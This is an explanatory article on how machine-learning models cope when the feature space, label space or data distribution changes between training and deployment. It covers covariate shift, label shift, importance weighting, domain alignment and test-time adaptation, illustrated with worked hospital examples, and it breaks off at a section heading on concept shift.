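# Changes in feature space and label space between training and deployment: the four cases

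## The four cases and how they are defined

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict answers from examples that include the correct ones. Each example pairs features, written x, with a label, written y. The features describe an object, and might be the entries in a patient's record or the pixels of a photograph. The label is the answer, such as whether the patient came back to hospital or which animal the photograph shows. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions closely match the labels. People then use the model on new objects whose labels are unknown.

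A model is often used in a different setting from the one it was trained in. A hospital may buy a model that another hospital built, or a bank may go on using one from three years ago. Researchers call the setting that supplied the training examples the source and the setting of use the target. Transfer learning is the study of how to carry knowledge from source to target. A target can differ from its source in four broad ways, depending on whether the possible inputs, the possible answers, both, or neither have changed. The case largely determines whether the old model will run at all and what the developer must find out about the target before adapting it.

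### The distribution behind the data

Statisticians describe a setting by its joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and label. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 400 after an emergency admission and 600 after a planned one. Within 30 days, 80 of the emergency patients and 30 of the planned ones return. If the type of admission is the only feature, the joint distribution has four entries: 8% of patients are emergencies who return, 32% are emergencies who do not, 3% are planned admissions who return and 57% are planned admissions who do not.

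The same four numbers factor in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

The first reading starts from the features. P(x) describes the mix of patients, 40% of whom are emergencies. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the features, which a predictive model learns to estimate. An emergency patient has a 20% chance of returning, compared with 5% for a planned one. The second reading starts from the labels. P(y) gives the overall readmission rate of 11%, and P(x|y) describes the patients in each class. About 73% of the patients who returned had been emergencies.

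Most learning methods assume that training data and future data share one joint distribution. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, treat this as part of the "independent and identically distributed" assumption, which also requires the examples to be statistically independent of one another. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, had earlier included the feature space in the assumption, so that the inputs must be of the same kinds as well as have the same distribution. Methods assume this because a low error on past examples is evidence about future ones only if the future ones resemble them.

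Training and deployment data often differ. Pan and Yang give the example of a system that locates a user indoors from WiFi signal strengths. These vary with the hour and the device, so a model trained on data from one phone may do worse on another. The textbook *Transfer Learning*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a gate-security system that was trained on indoor photographs of faces and then has to handle shadows, sunlight and passers-by.

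*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a thought experiment in which a classifier distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs. In the target, the photographs are exactly as before, but every label is flipped. Someone who sees only the target's photographs cannot distinguish this setting from one in which nothing changed. Learning a good classifier for the target is therefore impossible without some assumption about how source and target relate, and every adaptation method relies on one.

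### Two spaces, four cases

The four-case scheme first considers which inputs and answers are possible, before considering how likely they are. The feature space, X, is the set of all inputs a model can take, such as tables with 20 named columns or colour images of a fixed size. The label space, Y, is the set of all answers it can give, such as yes or no, or one of 1,000 object names. Zhang, Liu and Suen define an environment as the pair X × Y and place the learner, p(y|x), inside it. The table lists their four cases, with examples adapted from their review.

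| Case | Feature space X | Label space Y | An ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | A handwriting reader meets a writer with an unfamiliar style |
| 2 | unchanged | new | A system that estimated age from face photographs now has to give gender |
| 3 | new | unchanged | A system that recognised employees by face now has to recognise them by voice |
| 4 | new | new | A system that named objects in photographs now has to transcribe speech |

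Zhang, Liu and Suen call Case 1 the most widely considered and Case 4 the most difficult. Read literally, their definition excludes Case 1, because if X and Y both stay the same, so does X × Y, and the environment has not changed. They include the case by adding that the change comes from the conditional distribution p(y|x), which concerns probabilities rather than spaces.

Pan and Yang's older definitions avoid the difficulty because they include the probabilities. Pan and Yang define a domain as a feature space and a distribution over it, {X, P(x)}, and a task as a label space and the rule that links inputs to labels, {Y, P(y|x)}. Transfer learning is then any attempt to use knowledge from the source to improve prediction in the target when the domains, the tasks, or both differ.

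This leaves four things that can change, and they illustrate each with document classification, where each word is a feature that is either present or absent. Two collections in different languages have different feature spaces. If the language is the same but the topics differ, only P(x) changes. Sorting documents into ten categories instead of two changes the label space. Their example of a change in P(y|x) is a pair of collections whose documents fall very unevenly into the categories. This example is an odd fit, since the balance of categories primarily concerns P(y).

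The four cases differ in which spaces change, and Case 1 covers changes in probability alone. Probabilities can also change along with a space, as when a switch to an X-ray archive brings in a sicker population. Whether a change counts as a new space or a new distribution depends partly on how one describes the data, but the scheme works well as a first sorting.

### What can change inside Case 1

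Zhang, Liu and Suen describe Case 1 as a change in P(y|x) alone, which is too narrow, as the small hospital example shows. Suppose a second hospital takes 70% of its patients as emergencies instead of 40%, while an emergency patient still has a 20% chance of returning and a planned one 5%. P(y|x) is unchanged, but the overall readmission rate rises from 11% to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%, and a much larger share of the model's predictions are for emergency patients. Statisticians call a change in P(x) without a change in P(y|x) covariate shift.

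In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. If the first hospital's readmission rate doubled to 22%, but the mix of patients within the returning and non-returning groups stayed the same, an emergency patient's chance of returning would rise from 20% to about 36%. A change in P(y) therefore usually changes P(y|x) too. Concept shift is any change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input has different label probabilities. A new admissions policy could cause it even if the patient population stayed the same.

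The methods that Zhang, Liu and Suen review cover more cases than their definition does. One method weights each training example by how much more common its features are in the target than in the source. This corrects for a difference in P(x) between the two.

In practice, several changes usually occur together. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". They can arise when there is a change in an unrecorded cause that affects both the features and the outcome. Poverty in a hospital's district might be such a cause. If it becomes more common, P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) can all change, even though the underlying mechanisms all stay the same.

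A combined change can still be separated into parts for diagnosis. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first replace the source's P(x) with the target's while keeping the old P(y|x), then replace P(y|x) as well. They measure how much the model's average error changes at each step, and the two amounts add up to the total change. They also warn that a small fall in average accuracy, such as from 85% to 83% between two hospitals, may look harmless but conceal a large fall for one group of patients. Case 1, then, covers changes in P(x), in P(y) and in P(y|x), singly or together.

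### Seventeen problems, and two words with several meanings

*Recent Advances in Transfer Learning for Cross-Dataset Visual Recognition*, a 2017 survey of image recognition by Jing Zhang, Wanqing Li and colleagues, uses the same four-way split. They adopt Pan and Yang's definitions and sort problems by whether the feature spaces match and whether the label spaces match. They then divide the four scenarios into seventeen problems, mainly by what data the developer has.

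Seven of these problems belong to Case 1. In the first three, the target data are a few labelled examples, a few labelled and many unlabelled examples, or only unlabelled examples. In three more, the target data arrive in sequence over time, and in the seventh there are no target data during training. Case 2 has five problems, including few-shot learning, with perhaps a single example of each new class, and zero-shot learning, with none. Case 3 has three, which again differ in how many target labels there are. Case 4 has two.

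They wrote of Case 4 that "there is little work regarding this scenario", and attributed this to the difficulty of the problem and to the common assumption that plenty of labelled source data exist. Most of the work they found dealt with a milder version, in which the source had several kinds of input and the target had one of them, for instance colour and depth images in the source and only colour images in the target. They counted eight of the scheme's seventeen problems as scarcely studied.

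That has since changed, though it is hard to tell from later surveys by how much. Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning*, review more than 60 methods, including some that start from large pre-trained language models. But they count a method as heterogeneous if either the feature space or the label space differs, so their total mixes Cases 2, 3 and 4. Statisticians came to the subject later than machine-learning researchers. Kwon and Ham (2026), in *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets*, write that transfer between different feature spaces has had limited attention in statistics, and *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (2026) notes that most methods were developed for a shared feature space.

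The case numbers avoid the ambiguity of "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous", whose meanings vary between authors and sometimes within one paper. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines transfer as homogeneous when the feature space and the label space both stay the same, and as heterogeneous otherwise, so Case 1 is homogeneous and the other three are heterogeneous. Its introduction, however, uses the feature space alone, which would make Case 2 homogeneous. The textbook by Yang and colleagues requires identical label spaces for homogeneous transfer, but only overlapping feature spaces. If overlap means shared columns, transfer between two hospitals with 12 of 20 columns in common would be homogeneous under the textbook's definition and heterogeneous under the survey's.

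### A hospital model in all four cases

One example can illustrate all four cases. A hospital has trained a model that uses 20 columns of a patient's record (such as age, type of admission and blood results) to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The feature space X is the set of all possible rows with those 20 columns, and the label space Y has two members, yes and no. For simplicity, the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. It therefore consists of 21 numbers, the 20 weights and the constant.

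**Case 1** is a second hospital that keeps the same 20 columns and asks the same question. The danger is that the model runs there without errors, and its output gives no sign that the patients are different. For example, *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* fitted a model to 366 patients in one hospital and applied it, with the same coefficients, to 127 patients in another. The AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was hospitalised above one who was not, so guessing would score 0.5. The hospitalisation rate was similar in the two places, so a change in class frequency is an unlikely explanation. However, the second group included only 29 hospitalised patients, so some of the fall could be chance.

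Columns with the same name may also hold different measurements. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which a clinic measures in one setting and patients report in another. They also imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment differs. The remedy there is to calibrate the measurements, since reweighting the training patients does not help.

**Case 2** keeps the 20 columns but changes the label to which of five complications a patient will develop. The old model can still take the record as input, but it outputs only a probability of readmission, from which the five new probabilities cannot be derived. A logistic model for the new task needs 21 parameters for each complication, 105 in all, and the source data contain no complication labels for estimating them. The developer can hope to reuse only what the old model learned about extracting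 information from the record. Dropping one complication from a list of five, or adding a sixth, also changes the label space Y.

In **Case 3**, the readmission question stays the same but the input changes. The target hospital's record system may have different columns, or the only input may be a chest X-ray. Kwon and Ham point out that hospitals often cannot use a risk score built on another record system, because their own records hold different variables or store them in another form. The old model fails immediately on the new input. For example, an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million brightness values, while the model has 20 weights, none of which corresponds to a pixel. The answer still means the same thing, and the old model could still make the same predictions about a patient if somebody could supply the old columns.

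**Case 4** combines the two changes. The input is the X-ray, and the question is which of the five complications will occur. The old model cannot take the X-ray as input, and its possible outputs do not include the five complications. Anything worth carrying over must be more general than the model's 21 numbers, perhaps knowledge of disease that applies to both settings.

### What a developer may know about the target

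In all four cases, the developer needs information about the target as well as the source to decide how to adapt the model. This information comes in four main kinds, which differ greatly in cost and in what the developer can learn from them.

*Unlabelled inputs* are usually the easiest to get. A second hospital has thousands of patient records on the day it installs the model. A developer can use them to estimate the target's P(x) and see, for example, that emergencies are more common than at the source. The developer can't estimate P(y|x) from the records alone, as the example of the flipped cats and dogs showed.

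*Labelled examples* pair a target input with its correct answer and are the only direct evidence about P(y|x) in the target. They are harder to obtain than unlabelled examples because the hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back, and a doctor may have to read each chart to establish which complication occurred. In most transfer problems the target therefore has far fewer labelled examples than the source. Yang and colleagues call transfer supervised when the developer uses only a few labelled target examples, unsupervised when there are only unlabelled ones, and semi-supervised when there are a few labelled and many unlabelled ones.

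*Paired data* matter when the feature space is new. They are examples in which the same object appears in both the source and the target feature space, such as a patient who has both the old 20-column record and an X-ray, or whose details went into two record systems during a changeover. The pairs need no labels because they are used to connect one kind of input with the other. Kwon and Ham stress that machines often record such pairs without human annotation, so pairs can be abundant where labels are scarce. Developers of self-driving cars can also create pairs by simulating the same scene for an old sensor and a new one. Bao and colleagues describe methods that use a less direct link, connecting a collection of texts to a collection of images through a separate set of photographs that people have tagged with words.

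*Written descriptions of classes* help when the label space is new. Image researchers have long described animals by attributes such as "white", "hairy" or "four-legged". As Jing Zhang and colleagues explain, people write these attributes once per class rather than once per picture, so adding a class takes little work. A model that has learned to detect the attributes can then recognise an animal without having seen an example of it. In the hospital, the description might be a textbook paragraph on how pneumonia appears in blood results and on a chest image. Developers can also take descriptions from large bodies of ordinary text, which avoids annotation but gives them less control over the content.

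Sometimes the developer has no target data, because the model has to be ready before the first patient arrives or because privacy rules block access to the records. In Case 1, the developer can then train on several sources at once, hoping that whatever holds across all of them will also hold in the target. Researchers call this domain generalisation.

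## Same features and labels: when the inputs or the class frequencies change

When the feature space and the label space both stay the same, a developer can sometimes adapt a model without any labels from the target. This works if only one factor of the joint distribution has changed and unlabelled inputs reveal the change. The two ways of factoring P(x, y) give two such assumptions:

Covariate shift: P_target(x, y) = P_target(x) × P_source(y|x)

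Label shift: P_target(x, y) = P_target(y) × P_source(x|y)

Under covariate shift, the developer can learn P(y|x) from the labelled source records and the new P(x) from the unlabelled target records. Under label shift, the new factor is P(y), which the developer cannot observe directly without target labels. However, the class frequencies affect the mix of inputs, because P_target(x) is the sum over the classes of P_target(y) × P_source(x|y). The developer can estimate P_source(x|y) from the source records and P_target(x) from the unlabelled target records, so only the target class frequencies remain unknown.

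Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same unlabelled records perfectly but imply very different return rates. At the first hospital in the earlier example, 40% of patients were emergencies and 11% of all patients returned. Suppose that 50% of patients at a target hospital are emergencies. Under covariate shift, an emergency patient still has a 20% chance of returning and a planned one 5%, so 12.5% of patients will return. Under label shift, emergencies still make up about 73% of the patients who return and 36% of those who do not, so about 38% of patients must return for emergencies to make up 50% of the total.

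The developer therefore needs background knowledge to judge whether label shift or covariate shift is more plausible. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, follow earlier researchers in considering whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Label shift is plausible when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, a larger share of people with a cough have pneumonia, so P(y|x) rises, but pneumonia still causes the same symptoms. Covariate shift is plausible when the features cause the label. If an unrecorded cause affects both, neither assumption is strictly true, but one may still be a good approximation.

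### Covariate shift: weighting the source records

Training adjusts a model to make its average loss small, where the loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how wrong the prediction for one record is. The developer wants a small average loss on the target:

Σ P_target(x) × P(y|x) × L(x, y)

The sum runs over all combinations of features and label. Because P(y|x) is the same in both settings, it needs no subscript. Multiplying and dividing by P_source(x) gives

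Σ P_source(x) × P(y|x) × [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] × L(x, y)

When only the input distribution changes, importance weighting estimates the expected loss on the target by averaging over the source, with each record's loss multiplied by the weight w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x). It needs labels only from the source.

Suppose the source hospital's patients are 80% young and 20% old, while the target hospital's are 40% young and 60% old. The model is wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones.

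| Group | Source share | Target share | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 3 | 20% |

The expected error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% at the source and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14% at the target. The developer can predict the 14% before deployment by using the weights to average the source errors. They can also retrain the model with the weights, so that a mistake on an old patient counts six times as much as a mistake on a young one.

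Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few records count for a lot. Statisticians often measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Suppose that, of 1,000 source records, 800 have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The weighted records give estimates roughly as precise as 500 records from the target would.

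With 20 columns instead of one, the developer can't simply count how common each kind of patient is. The lecture notes for MIT's machine-learning course *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) give another method, in which the developer mixes equal numbers of source and target records and trains a classifier to predict which setting each record came from. A record's weight is the predicted probability of "target" divided by that of "source". For an old patient in the example, these are 75% and 25%, which gives a weight of 3, as before. If the mixture contains four times as many target records as source records, the ratio is four times too large and the developer has to divide it by four.

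Weighting cannot help where the source has no data. If the source hospital had never treated an old patient, the weight would be 60% divided by zero, and there would be no record to apply it to. The model's error on old patients would be unknown, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the source's P(y|x) is not defined for such patients. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the problem affects every adaptation method, so without overlap between source and target the developer needs a further assumption. Very little overlap is almost as bad. If two of the 1,000 source patients were old, each would have a weight of 300, and the effective sample size would fall to about six. Lipton and colleagues note that a developer may then prefer the biased unweighted model to a very noisy weighted one.

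How much weighting changes a model also depends on the kind of model. A logistic regression often can't fit both young and old patients well, and the weights determine which group it fits better. A large neural network may fit every training record, leaving no compromise for the weights to alter. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded later if the network could separate the classes in the training data. Two common training techniques, a penalty on large parameters and batch normalisation, restored some of the effect, but it is unclear how large a penalty would produce the right amount of weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same early effect on small colour photographs. Its three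 covariate-shift experiments showed little difference in accuracy with and without weights, although the artificial datasets may have been a poor test.

More recent evidence on tabular data suggests that a better model can matter more than importance weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, tested a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many tables that predicts on a new one from labelled example rows, without adjusting for the shift. Their comparison included XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, with and without importance weights. They used two engineering datasets, one on the noise of aircraft wings (1,503 records) and one on the strength of concrete (1,030 records). For each dataset, they trained on 70% of the records and created two different shifts by resampling the rest. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over ten repetitions.

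| Dataset | XGBoost, unweighted | XGBoost, weighted | TabPFN, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise, first shift | 11.64 | 11.74 | 3.11 |
| Wing noise, second shift | 3.57 | 3.60 | 1.65 |
| Concrete, first shift | 5.73 | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Concrete, second shift | 7.80 | 6.99 | 4.95 |

In every row, weighting changed XGBoost's error by less than the standard error of the unweighted result, and TabPFN did best. TabPFN was also compared with pseudo-labelling, a method that uses one model's predictions on target inputs as substitute labels for choosing another model. In these simulations, five-sixths of the source data lay in the lower half of the range and five-sixths of the target data lay in the upper half. TabPFN had the lower error for four of the five curves.

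These results don't show that TabPFN is especially resistant to shift. It may just be a better predictor on small tables, and the comparison has no unshifted test to separate the two explanations. The resampled test records came from the same range as the training records, so the experiment gives little evidence about targets that the source barely covers.

### Label shift: working back from the predictions

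Lipton and colleagues begin with a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months the model flags about that share. One week in January, it flags 5%. Since the model hasn't changed, the patients must have changed. But the true rate of pneumonia is probably not 5%, because the model produces both false positives and false negatives.

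Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, corrects for those mistakes. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the patients who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, the share of positive predictions is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. Later the share rises to 31%. Under label shift, sick and healthy patients look the same as before, so the sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The new prevalence π must then satisfy

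0.31 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)

which gives π = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30. Prevalence has tripled, although positive predictions have not even doubled.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning produces a system of linear equations. The developer runs the model on labelled source records that it did not train on, and counts how often it predicts class i when the true class is j. These proportions form the confusion matrix, C. If μ is the list of shares that the model predicts for each class in the target, and w is the list of ratios P_target(y) / P_source(y), then

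C × w = μ

In the two-class example, the equations are 0.08w₁ + 0.09w₀ = 0.31 and 0.02w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 0.69. The solution is w₁ = 3 for the sick and w₀ ≈ 0.78 for the healthy, which matches the increase in the sick from 10% to 30% and the decrease in the healthy from 90% to 70%.

The method works with any classifier, even an inaccurate one, if three conditions hold. P(x|y) must be the same in both settings, every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the confusion matrix must be invertible so that the equations have a single solution. With two classes, the last condition only requires the sensitivity to differ from the false-positive rate, but in practice the difference should be large. With the figures above, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. If the sensitivity were only 20%, the same error would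 shift it by 10 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove shrinks as the number of source and target records grows, and becomes very large when the classifier can barely tell two classes apart.

The developer can then retrain the model, giving each source record the weight of its class. Sampling error sometimes makes a weight negative, which would train the model to make mistakes on that class, so Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

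A quicker option is to correct the model's scores. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) × P(y). Since only P(y) has changed, the new probability of each class is proportional to the old one multiplied by its weight. For a patient with a score of 0.50, this gives

(0.50 × 3) / (0.50 × 3 + 0.50 × 0.78) ≈ 0.79

Any patient with an old score above about 0.21 is now more likely than not to have the disease. This correction requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about half of the source patients who scored 0.50 had the disease.

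Lipton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, whose class frequencies they had changed. In one test they removed half of the images of one digit from the source. Comparing the model's predictions on source and target detected the change more reliably than a leading method for comparing the images themselves. The main alternative method for estimating the weights could handle only about 8,000 images, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of images. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had described a similar estimator in 1966.

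They also warn that the correction can damage a model when the class frequencies haven't changed, and suggest testing for a shift first. You can also check the label-shift assumption itself by weighting the source records and comparing their inputs with the target's. If the assumption holds, the two should match apart from sampling error. However, in the example with 50% emergencies, where the type of admission is the only feature, the weighted records would match perfectly even if the assumption were wrong.

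### Aligning the source and target inputs

The comparison needs a measure of the distance between two sets of inputs. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A function φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the MMD is the distance between the average lists in the two settings:

MMD² = ‖ average of φ(x) in the source − average of φ(x) in the target ‖²

The result depends on φ. Suppose the source has two patients aged 30 and 70, and the target has two aged 50. If φ(x) is the age alone, both averages are 50 and the MMD is zero. If φ(x) also includes the square of the age, the squares average 2,900 in the source and 2,500 in the target, so the MMD is no longer zero. In practice, researchers use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, which lets them use a very long list of features as φ(x) without writing it out. With a suitable kernel, the MMD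 is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Developers can also use this distance in training. In a neural network, the backbone is the set of layers that turns an input x into a general representation z, and the head is the last layer, which turns z into a label. Alignment methods train the backbone to give z the same distribution in the source and the target. With MMD, the whole network minimises

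label loss on the source + λ × MMD² between the source and target representations

where λ sets how much alignment counts. Without the first term, the backbone could turn every input into zero, which would align the two settings perfectly and make the representation useless.

Adversarial alignment replaces the MMD with a second classifier, which predicts from z whether an input came from the source or the target. Each of the three parts has its own goal:

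- The domain classifier minimises its own loss, L_domain, at telling source from target.
- The head minimises L_label, the loss on the source labels.
- The backbone minimises L_label − λ × L_domain, so its updates make labels easier to predict and the two settings harder to tell apart.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a simple way to train all three at once. A "gradient reversal layer" sits between the backbone and the domain classifier. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal going back to the backbone by −1, so updates that would have made the settings easier to distinguish now do the opposite. If alignment succeeds completely, the domain classifier can do no better than a 50% guess, and its loss per record is log 2, or about 0.69.

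The theory behind alignment comes from an error bound by Ben-David and co-authors. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give it in this form, which holds with high probability for every model h in a class of models H:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ* + sampling term

The source error is the model's error on the labelled training records. The second term, ½ d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. The third term, λ* (unrelated to the λ above), is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single model in H can achieve. The sampling term shrinks as the number of records grows. If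 the source error is 8%, ½ d is 10% and λ* is 3%, the target error is at most 21% plus the sampling term.

Alignment methods reduce the first two terms, but they can increase λ*, which depends on target labels that the developer doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues show how large this increase can be with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 if x is above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 if x is below 1½. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right in both settings.

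Now suppose the backbone adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect, but the labels are reversed. The source input −0.25 becomes 0.75 and has label 1, while the target input 1.75 also becomes 0.75 and has label 0. A head's prediction at 0.75 is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two settings. The same is true at every other point, so the source and target errors always add up to 1, and a head that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds because λ* has risen from 0 to 1.

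A different backbone could have mapped each target input x to 2 − x. That alignment would be just as perfect, but it would match the labels and give no errors. The two alignments can't be told apart using unlabelled data. The example also shows that an unchanged P(y|x) is not enough to keep P(y|z) the same. One rule labels both settings correctly, but P(y|z) still reverses because the backbone merges inputs that have different labels. This contradicts the MIT notes, which treat an unchanged P(y|x) as implying an unchanged P(y|z).

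A second problem arises when the class frequencies differ. If z has the same distribution in both settings, the model must predict each class at the same rate in both. Suppose prevalence is 10% in the source and 30% in the target. The model's share of positive predictions cannot match both figures, so its source and target error rates must add up to at least 20%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general inequality that also covers imperfect alignment, but it is looser and gives a lower bound of only about 2% in this example.

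They also looked for the effect in practice, using adversarial alignment on three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four of the transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell as training continued, even though accuracy on the source kept improving. A developer with no target labels would have no direct way to tell when to stop training.

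### What happened on real tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports the largest early test of such methods on tables, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. In each task, the target records differ from the training records in a specific way, such as coming from another region. The researchers compared 19 methods and gave each one 100 rounds of tuning on every task it could run on. Some methods need training data from several groups, such as several regions, so they could run on only ten of the tasks.

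They first measured how much accuracy a well-tuned tree model lost on the target. The loss ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting incomes in a different region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly. In one task, which resembles the hospital example, the model predicted whether diabetic patients would return within 30 days, and the target patients came to the hospital by a different route from those in training. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points. These losses are probably larger than they would be in a random sample of tables, since the researchers included only tasks with a clear drop.

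No method eliminated the losses or consistently beat ordinary tree models. Methods designed to withstand shift sometimes narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but mostly by doing worse on the source. Models that were more accurate on the source were generally also more accurate on the target, with a correlation of 0.81.

The drop in accuracy was largest where the class frequencies had changed most, with a correlation of about 0.7. The methods in the study often reduced accuracy on both source and target, but the study gave them no target data, not even unlabelled records. The adversarial and MMD methods could therefore align only different groups within the training data. Importance weighting and Black Box Shift Estimation are label-shift methods that might help, but they need at least unlabelled target records, so the study couldn't test them. A change in class frequencies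 also doesn't by itself show label shift in the strict sense, because P(x|y) may have changed too.

The TableShift results predate the current tabular foundation models, and there is still little evidence of how these models perform on the same tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which describes itself as the first such evaluation, compares nine of them but covers only three of the 15 TableShift tasks.

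### Adapting while the model is in use

The methods described so far all prepare a model before deployment. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model as unlabelled inputs arrive, usually without access to the source data. Most of the research concerns images, where small changes can greatly reduce accuracy. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a standard image classifier whose accuracy falls from 76.1% on ordinary photographs to 18% on versions with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions.

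One of the simplest methods uses batch normalisation. Many networks rescale their internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both stored during training. Fog changes these statistics, so the stored values no longer fit. The method recalculates them from each new batch of images. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised average accuracy on a set of corrupted photographs with ten classes from 57.5% to 78.0%. Accuracy on images with altered contrast rose from 33.9% to 86.9%. For a few mild corruptions, such as changes in brightness, accuracy fell slightly.

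The same technique can fail badly when images arrive grouped by class. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model on photographs and applied it to pictures in other styles, such as cartoons and sketches. They recalculated the statistics and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the classes were mixed, but when images of the same class arrived in blocks, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. This is probably because the average of a batch of mostly dogs reflects what dogs look like as well as the drawing style, so subtracting it removes information the model needs.

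*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) studies the problem in a simple mathematical model. Two equally common classes are centred at −2 and +2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the positive class above zero and has an error of 2.3%. Adaptation moves this threshold to the average of the new inputs. If every input moves up by 1, the unchanged classifier's error rises to 8.0%, and moving the threshold to 1 brings it back to 2.3%. But the average also becomes 1 if the class centres stay fixed and the positive class grows to 75% of the inputs. In that case, the unchanged classifier's error stays at 2.3%, while moving the threshold to 1 raises it to 11.9%. Adaptation moves the threshold in the wrong direction here, because the best threshold is slightly below zero.

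Batch size matters too, because the average of a small batch is noisy. Jhawar and Wang prove that moving the threshold helps only when the shift is larger than a critical size, which for these two classes is roughly 2.24 / √n for a batch of n inputs. That is about 0.45 for a batch of 25 and 0.22 for a batch of 100.

They then tested four adaptation methods on real images, with the option of leaving the model alone. Across 675 artificial deployments built from corrupted photographs, leaving it alone was the best choice about half the time. In 270 pairs of deployments, only the order of the images differed, and the best choice changed in 157 of these pairs. A program that chooses a method from overall statistics cannot detect differences in order. Giving it information about how the model's outputs changed over time reduced the average loss from choosing wrongly to 0.3 percentage points, compared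 with 1.2 to 4.1 points for versions of an existing selection method. The advantage disappeared when the researchers varied the deployments at random, so information about order isn't always useful.

Adaptation also takes time, which most evaluations ignore. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods under various limits. In one setup, images arrive at a fixed rate and are lost if the model is still busy. A method that can process only half of the batches must be twice as accurate on those as the unchanged model to match it overall. The method that most often won without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed tests. The best method depended on both the corruption and the limit.

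A few target labels can prevent much of the harm from adapting. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a controller that requests labels for a few images and uses them to decide, batch by batch, whether to adapt. When the images arrived in blocks of one class, the controller reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 22.6% from always adapting, but it barely beat the unchanged model's 50.9%. On another collection, always using the adapted predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, while using labels to choose between the adapted and original predictions reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

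## Same features and labels: when the link between them changes

Importance weighting can't correct for concept shift, a change in P(y|x), because it reuses the source's P(y|x). Label-shift methods correct only for changes in P(y|x) that follow from new class frequencies. For any other change, the developer needs labels from the target or outside knowledge about what has changed.

### Where concept shift comes from

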